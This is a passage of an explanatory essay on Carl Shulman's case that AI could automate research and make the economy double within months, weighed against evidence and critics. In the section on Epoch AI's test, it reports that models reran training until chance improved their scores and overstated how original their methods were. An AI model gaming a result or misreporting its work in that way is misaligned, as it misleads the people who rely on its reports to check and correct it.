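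Self-reports are weak evidence, though. In April 2026, Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* called even a fourfold gain very unlikely, if that means AI helps as much as having every technical employee work four hours for each hour that passes. The amount of code written isn't a reliable measure of the speedup either. METR (2026) showed that an eightfold rise in code output is consistent with coding being at least 23 times faster, with researchers spending most of the time they save on other work. Coding could also have sped up much less, with the extra code being very valuable.

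Anthropic has also estimated that Claude, its AI model, led 26 percent of the company's research in August 2026, up from less than 1 percent in February. The estimate is based on ratings by Anthropic's own models, and humans supervised the work. If Claude did its share instantly and gave no other help, research would go only 1.35 times as fast, so the share can't explain a doubling unless Claude also speeds up the work that people lead. The rapid rise matters more for Shulman's argument than the level, but it covers only half a year. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* says that AI can't yet design and develop its own successor unaided.

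### Research without human help

Owen and Bye (2026), in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, describe a test in which Epoch AI asked models to make a discovery by themselves. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 each received 3,000 hours of chip time, without internet access, to invent a better way of improving a model after its initial training. Epoch AI compared the results with a recent human method that neither model had seen. Sol achieved 15 percent of the human method's gain, apparently by copying older techniques, and Fable 5's method brought no improvement.

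Both models also repeated nearly identical training runs until chance produced a better score, and described their methods as more original than they were. A lab would have to check such work line by line, which would use up some of the human time AI is meant to save. Newer models that had probably read about the human method during training still didn't match it, so the models had trouble carrying out ideas as well as coming up with them.

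These results count against the worked series' assumption that AI does all the research. They don't conflict with METR's estimate, because AI can double a lab's output while people still choose the ideas and check the results. Shulman expected the loop to begin that way, with AI that still has serious weaknesses. But one test of one kind of invention can't show how far off full automation is, and Owen and Bye say recent models did far better than models from a year earlier would have.

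## Estimating how fast the economy could double

Shulman's third estimate covers the whole economy, including its factories, mines and power stations. World output now doubles about every 15 years. Shulman thinks AI and robots could cut the doubling time to less than a year, and later to a few months.

The supply of labour currently limits how fast the economy can grow. A company that builds a second factory also needs a second staff, and the world's population grows by only about 1 percent a year. If investors added machines faster than the workforce grew, each machine would have fewer people to run it and would earn less, until nobody wanted to build another. Shulman told 80,000 Hours that many people won't give up spending now for a 2 percent return, but that a lot of them would for 100 percent.

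This limit disappears if factories can make workers too. The economy can then turn its output into chips, robots and machines that help build the next batch. The growth rate depends on how long the whole system takes to produce another of the same size. If that takes a year, output doubles every year without any new inventions.

Inventions would make growth faster still. *Explosive growth from AI automation* (Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023), a review that Shulman recommends, estimates from US data that doubling research effort eventually raises productivity by about 0.32 of a doubling. Growth would then keep accelerating if doubling all the machines and AI workers raised output by more than another 0.68 of a doubling. That is a gain of about 60 percent, so growth could speed up even if the economy fell well short of copying itself perfectly.

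### Payback times for chips, robots and solar panels

Shulman starts his estimate of the copying time with payback times, meaning how long a machine must work to earn or produce what it cost to make. A $30,000 H100 chip that does $100 worth of work an hour pays for itself in 300 hours, or less than two weeks of continuous work.

Expanding chip production quickly would raise chip prices. In 2022 TSMC had revenue of about $70 billion and plant and equipment worth about $100 billion. To recover that $100 billion in one year, it would have to raise its revenue about 2.4-fold. Even if the price of a finished chip rose by as much, the chip would still earn back its price in a month.

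The assumption that one chip replaces one skilled worker matters much more. If replacing a worker takes 100 chips, as in Ord's example, payback takes more than three years. The $100 wage would also fall as AI workers became plentiful, so the 300-hour estimate is more accurate for the first chips than for later ones.

Industrial robots cost $50,000 to $100,000, and Shulman thinks that with good enough software one could replace several factory workers. He told Patel that a factory worker can earn $50,000 a year. A robot that works four times as many hours would produce about $200,000 worth of labour a year, so it would pay for itself in three to six months. Binder (2026), in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, calculates that a $30,000 robot replacing a $30-an-hour worker around the clock would pay for itself in six weeks.

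For solar panels, Shulman measures payback in energy instead of money. The best panels take less than a year to generate the energy used to make them, and some thin-film panels in equatorial deserts take about two-thirds of a year. He notes that the price of solar panels has fallen from about $1,800 per watt in the 1950s to about $1, and he expects roughly another tenfold improvement. That would cut the energy payback time to about a month. But the historical figures are for price, and a tenfold fall in price doesn't guarantee a tenfold fall in the energy needed to make a panel.

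### From payback time to doubling time

A short payback time doesn't mean the economy can double equally fast. The price of a robot includes only a small part of the cost of the factory that made it, because the factory will make robots for perhaps ten years. An economy that doubles in one year has to build a whole new factory for that year's output. Shulman estimates that this raises capital costs about tenfold.

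He then offsets the increase with a roughly tenfold saving from mass production, better technology and the removal of human mental labour. He concludes that the number of robots could double in less than a year, and in months as the technology improves. The result depends heavily on this saving, which is his judgement rather than a measurement.

The tenfold increase also applies only to a doubling time of one year. If the economy doubles in three months, a ten-year factory has to pay for itself in three months, so by the same reasoning the capital cost rises 40-fold. The table shows how soon a $50,000 robot that does $200,000 worth of work a year could earn back its higher cost, assuming that its whole original price is the cost of ten-year factories.

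| Saving from scale and technology | Doubling time |
|---|---|
| None | 19 months |
| 3-fold | 11 months |
| 10-fold | 6 months |
| 40-fold | 3 months |

These times are too long in that faster growth doesn't raise the cost of materials in the same way, but too short in that they value the robot's work at today's wages. Still, doubling in about a year would require only modest savings, while doubling in three months would require very large ones.

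Binder uses US government tables for 2017 rather than wages. The tables record what each of 402 industries buys from the others, along with the machines and buildings each one uses. He uses them to calculate the fastest rate at which the industries could reproduce themselves if robots did the work. In his calculation, output doubles about once a year, or in well under two years with construction delays. Making the robots and chips ten times as expensive hardly changes the result, because they are a small part of total output.

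This is better evidence than the payback times because it includes the steel, electricity and machine tools that every copy needs. It supports a doubling time of one to two years with existing production methods. Doubling in a few months, as Shulman estimates, would require much better technology, which he expects a huge AI research workforce to provide.

Binder's fastest-growing economy produces mostly machinery, materials and energy. If people consume half of its output, that economy doubles every 20 months. Binder measures physical output and does not try to predict gross domestic product (GDP), because the prices of manufactured goods would collapse.

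### Human hands before robots

Robots would be scarce at first, so Shulman expects AI to start by directing human workers. An untrained person could wear a headset connected to a smartphone, and an AI could watch through the camera and explain each movement. Billions of people already own smartphones. Even in advanced factories, workers spend much of their time looking at things and deciding what to do, so the same number of people could do far more manual work if AI took over the thinking. Shulman suggests this might raise output five- to tenfold in places where skills are scarce.

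Meanwhile, car factories would switch to making robots, much as American factories switched to weapons in the Second World War. Shulman says the car industry makes more than 60 million cars a year and could make a billion human-sized robots instead. The weights roughly match, since 60 million cars at 1.5 tonnes each weigh 90 million tonnes, as much as a billion robots at 90 kilograms each.

The car industry's costs are harder to match. Its revenue is about $2 trillion a year, which would come to $2,000 per robot if it made a billion of them. Shulman's robots cost $50,000 each, and Binder reports that Tesla is aiming for $20,000 for its humanoid robot. Robots also contain far more precision parts per kilogram than cars do, so the factories would need new equipment and suppliers.

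One of those parts, the high-precision reducer, already limits humanoid robot production to about 500,000 a year, according to Epoch AI's *How fast could robot production scale up*. Reducers are the gears that let a motor move a joint slowly and accurately. The limit is about 30 times current output, but Shulman's billion is 2,000 times the limit. Epoch AI expects the limit to rise as suppliers respond to demand.

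Binder also modelled the transition from today's economy, which is slower in the model than Shulman's account suggests. Total production takes several years to double, because there are few robots at the start and few of the machine tools needed to make more. Electricity generation doubles in about four years and again in the next two. Robot production reaches tens of millions a year within a few years. Prices of physical goods rise at first, as investors compete for machinery and construction workers.

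### What living things show

Shulman uses biology to show that physical systems can copy themselves quickly. Some bacteria divide every 20 to 60 minutes when food is abundant. The fastest cyanobacteria, which live on sunlight, double in a day or less, and duckweed takes a couple of days. Fruit flies can multiply a hundredfold in a few weeks, and each new fly has a small brain.

Rob Wiblin pointed out in the 80,000 Hours interview that larger and more complicated organisms generally reproduce more slowly. Shulman agreed, but he thinks much of this trend comes from the difficulty of finding food and, in humans, from the years spent learning. Within six weeks, farm chickens with unlimited food grow far larger than wild adults, and AI systems can skip the learning because they can be copied.

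These examples show that no law of physics requires copying to take years. They are little evidence of how soon engineers could match them, because a bacterium builds itself from simple molecules in the water around it, while a chip factory needs thousands of specialised parts from other companies. Shulman treats the biological cases as evidence of what is possible, but he derives his estimate of months separately, from the costs of familiar kinds of robot and the savings he expects.

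Davidson and MacAskill go further in *When will AI transform the physical world?* They discuss three phases: human labour directed by AI, then machines that copy themselves, then manufacturing with atomic precision. They also discuss the case for doubling times of a week. Shulman regards atomically precise manufacturing as controversial, and his own estimate doesn't depend on it.

### Why computers have not already done this

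If machines can replace labour, decades of better computers might already have raised growth. Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026) quotes the Stanford economist Charles Jones, who notes that a desktop computer has about 100 million times the power of the best machines of the early 1970s, but its user is not 100 million times as productive.

Shulman answers that computers have so far done only a narrow range of tasks. At his historical rate, each doubling of computing power brings a fifth of a doubling in the industry's revenue, so a 100-million-fold increase in computing power raises revenue only about 40-fold. Until recently, computers also added little to the world's total thinking power. Even 10 million H100s a year would add only about 0.1 percent to the computing power of 8 billion human brains.

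This explains why past growth stayed flat, but it leaves open whether computers will learn to do the rest of the work.

### The tasks that remain

Economists' most common objection is that some work will be hard to automate and will hold back everything else. This happened with farming, which was once most of the economy. As farms became more productive, food became cheap, and further improvements in farming now add little to total output. This is an example of the Baumol effect, in which sectors that improve slowly take up a growing share of the economy.

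Shulman says many of these objections assume a weaker AI than the one he describes. When someone says companies will still need human managers or marketing staff, he replies that people can learn those jobs, so an AI that can do every human job can do them too. That follows from his definition, but the argument then depends on whether and when such an AI will exist.

He also argues that a bottleneck can limit growth only after the economy has grown enormously. If 1 percent of the economy is hard to automate and eventually makes up 99 percent of it, while everything else has grown a thousandfold, he estimates that people would be at least a hundred times richer.

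Erdil and Besiroglu give a formula for the total gain. Let *f* be the share of tasks that only people can do, and let σ measure how easily more of one task makes up for less of another. If machines do unlimited amounts of everything else and people move to the remaining tasks, output rises by a factor of (1/*f*)^(1/(1−σ)).

| Share of tasks left to people | σ = 0 (no substitution) | σ = 1/3 | σ = 1/2 | σ = 0.7 |
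|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 4× | 8× | 16× | 100× |
| 10% | 10× | 32× | 100× | 2,200× |
| 5% | 20× | 89× | 400× | 22,000× |

They cite US estimates of 0.45 to 0.87 for σ, which measures how easily capital replaces labour. If σ is in that range, output can rise more than tenfold even if people still do a quarter of tasks. However, the formula assumes unlimited machine labour. If AI adds only nine times the present amount of work to each task, output can rise at most tenfold.

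The growth rate also depends on how long the gain takes. A hundredfold increase over ten years averages 58 percent a year, but over 40 years it averages 12 percent. Erdil and Besiroglu define explosive growth as more than 30 percent a year, so a hundredfold gain meets their definition only if it happens within about 17 years.

The economists who expect slow growth use the same kind of formula with a longer schedule. In *Past Automation and Future A.I*, Jones and Tonetti (2026) measured how automation has contributed to US growth since 1950. They found that productivity growth would have been 87 percent lower if businesses had automated no new tasks after 1950. Most of the gain comes from giving more tasks to machines, because machines improve much faster than people do.

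When Jones and Tonetti project this pattern forward, growth reaches only 2.5 percent a year by 2075. If the whole economy instead improves as fast as the computer industry has, incomes in their model become infinite around 2060. This explosion happens only when machines take over the last "weak links", the tasks that still limit all the others. Jones likewise says in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026) that faster growth requires automating the vast majority of these tasks.

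Jones and Tonetti therefore agree with Shulman that full automation leads to explosive growth, but they disagree with him about how long the last tasks will take to automate. Bayesian Investor's *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) criticises them on this point. Jones and Tonetti's fastest scenario has growth of 13 percent by 2040, while the blogger expects at least 30 percent because automation will come sooner. Data from 1950 onwards can't settle the disagreement, since no machine in that period could learn new jobs the way a person can.

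Physical work could be a lasting bottleneck. Shulman thinks robots have lagged mainly because they lack good control software, and that people could do the manual work until factories had made enough robots. Binder adds that operators have used remote-controlled arms to handle radioactive material since the late 1940s, so machines with a competent controller can already do skilled work. He calculates that if one task in 20 still needs a person, production could grow 20-fold before running out of workers. That matches the strictest case in the table, though it assumes that workers can retrain and move to the remaining tasks.

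Some customers may also want a human to serve them even if a machine does the job better. Shulman argues that a robot nanny could give a child constant attention, with more skill and patience than any person. A human nanny would also be expensive in a rich society. If incomes are roughly equal, a parent has to work about an hour to pay for an hour of someone else's time, and Shulman doubts that many would make that trade.

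Erdil and Besiroglu think people might insist on humans for 5 to 10 percent of current tasks. If the elasticity of substitution between tasks (σ) is 0.7, output could still rise by a factor of thousands. This preference for humans matters even less for physical growth, because the production of steel, chips and robots can keep expanding without human services such as childcare.

### Factories and experiments that take time

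Building a chip factory takes years. Shulman says companies such as TSMC expand cautiously because a slump can ruin a chipmaker that has overbuilt, and because new staff take a long time to train. If demand were certain and AI supplied the expertise, both reasons would largely disappear. He points out that Tesla and Amazon grew by 30 to 50 percent a year while building factories and warehouses and hiring people.

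Wiblin objected that such companies can draw trained workers and equipment from the rest of the economy, which the economy as a whole can't do. Shulman replied that Tesla came to use a large share of the world's supply of its kind of battery, so its suppliers had to grow too. But even a company growing 50 percent a year takes about 20 months to double, so these examples fit Binder's estimate better than a doubling time of a few months.

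Shulman takes more seriously the possibility that some essential step needs a fixed amount of time. For example, a crystal may need days to grow, hot metal needs time to cool, and a pregnancy takes nine months. He thinks AI could get around most such delays by running many experiments at once or simulating them, as AlphaFold does when it predicts protein shapes. He said he hadn't found a good example of a step that would stop fast growth, and invited people to suggest one.

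A process can still slow growth without stopping it. In Binder's calculation, ordinary construction delays lengthen the doubling time from about one year towards two. If the economy is to double in three months, a step that takes six weeks uses about half of that time.

### Regulation

Governments could also prevent the expansion, as many did with nuclear power. Shulman thinks the comparison is weak because rejecting nuclear power means giving up only somewhat cheaper and cleaner electricity, while a country that rejects an automated economy might see its neighbours become a hundred times richer and much stronger militarily. He expects places like the United Arab Emirates to welcome the factories if larger countries refuse them.

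Erdil and Besiroglu also think regulation is unlikely to block explosive growth. They note that England banned the export of machinery and the emigration of skilled workers during the Industrial Revolution, but smugglers defeated the ban. However, advanced AI needs large data centres, which are easier to find than a smuggled blueprint, and the review says this makes regulation more plausible than it seemed ten years earlier.

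Shulman hopes that governments will slow this growth down. An economy that doubled every year instead of every month would leave more time to deal with new weapons or AI systems that escape control. The great powers would have to agree to slow down, because each would fear falling behind. His doubling times are therefore closer to a technical limit than to a forecast of what governments would allow.

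Erdil and Besiroglu examine nine objections and judge each one unlikely or very unlikely to prevent explosive growth. Even so, they put the chance of such growth this century at only about 50 percent if AI can do nearly all work, partly because the economic models have never been tested under such conditions. Their estimate is for growth of 30 percent a year, which would double the economy in 2.6 years, so it doesn't cover Shulman's much faster figures. Their review is not fully independent of Shulman, who gave feedback on it and advised Open Philanthropy, which paid for it. Binder works for Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving.

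### Growth and robots in late 2026

None of this shows up in economic statistics yet. In August 2026 Conversable Economist remarked that US growth had stayed at about 2 percent a year for half a century even as computing got steadily cheaper. Even a rise in growth would be hard to interpret, because GDP counts building data centres as investment whether or not their AI later replaces any workers.

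Such figures are not evidence for or against a claim about full automation. Erdil and Besiroglu show that if machines take over tasks at a steady pace, growth stays slow for a long time and then rises sharply as the last bottlenecks disappear. Jones and Tonetti expect modest growth in the near term for the same reason. Both Shulman and his critics would predict ordinary growth in 2026, while people still do much of the work, so Shulman can't claim the lack of acceleration as support either.

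Robot production is more informative, because his doubling times depend on it directly. Epoch AI finds that robot output doubles about every three years, averaged across robot types, and can't grow much faster until new factories open. Shulman would expect slow growth now, since robots still lack the software to do most jobs. If they gain that software and output still takes years to double, his estimate of months will look much too short.
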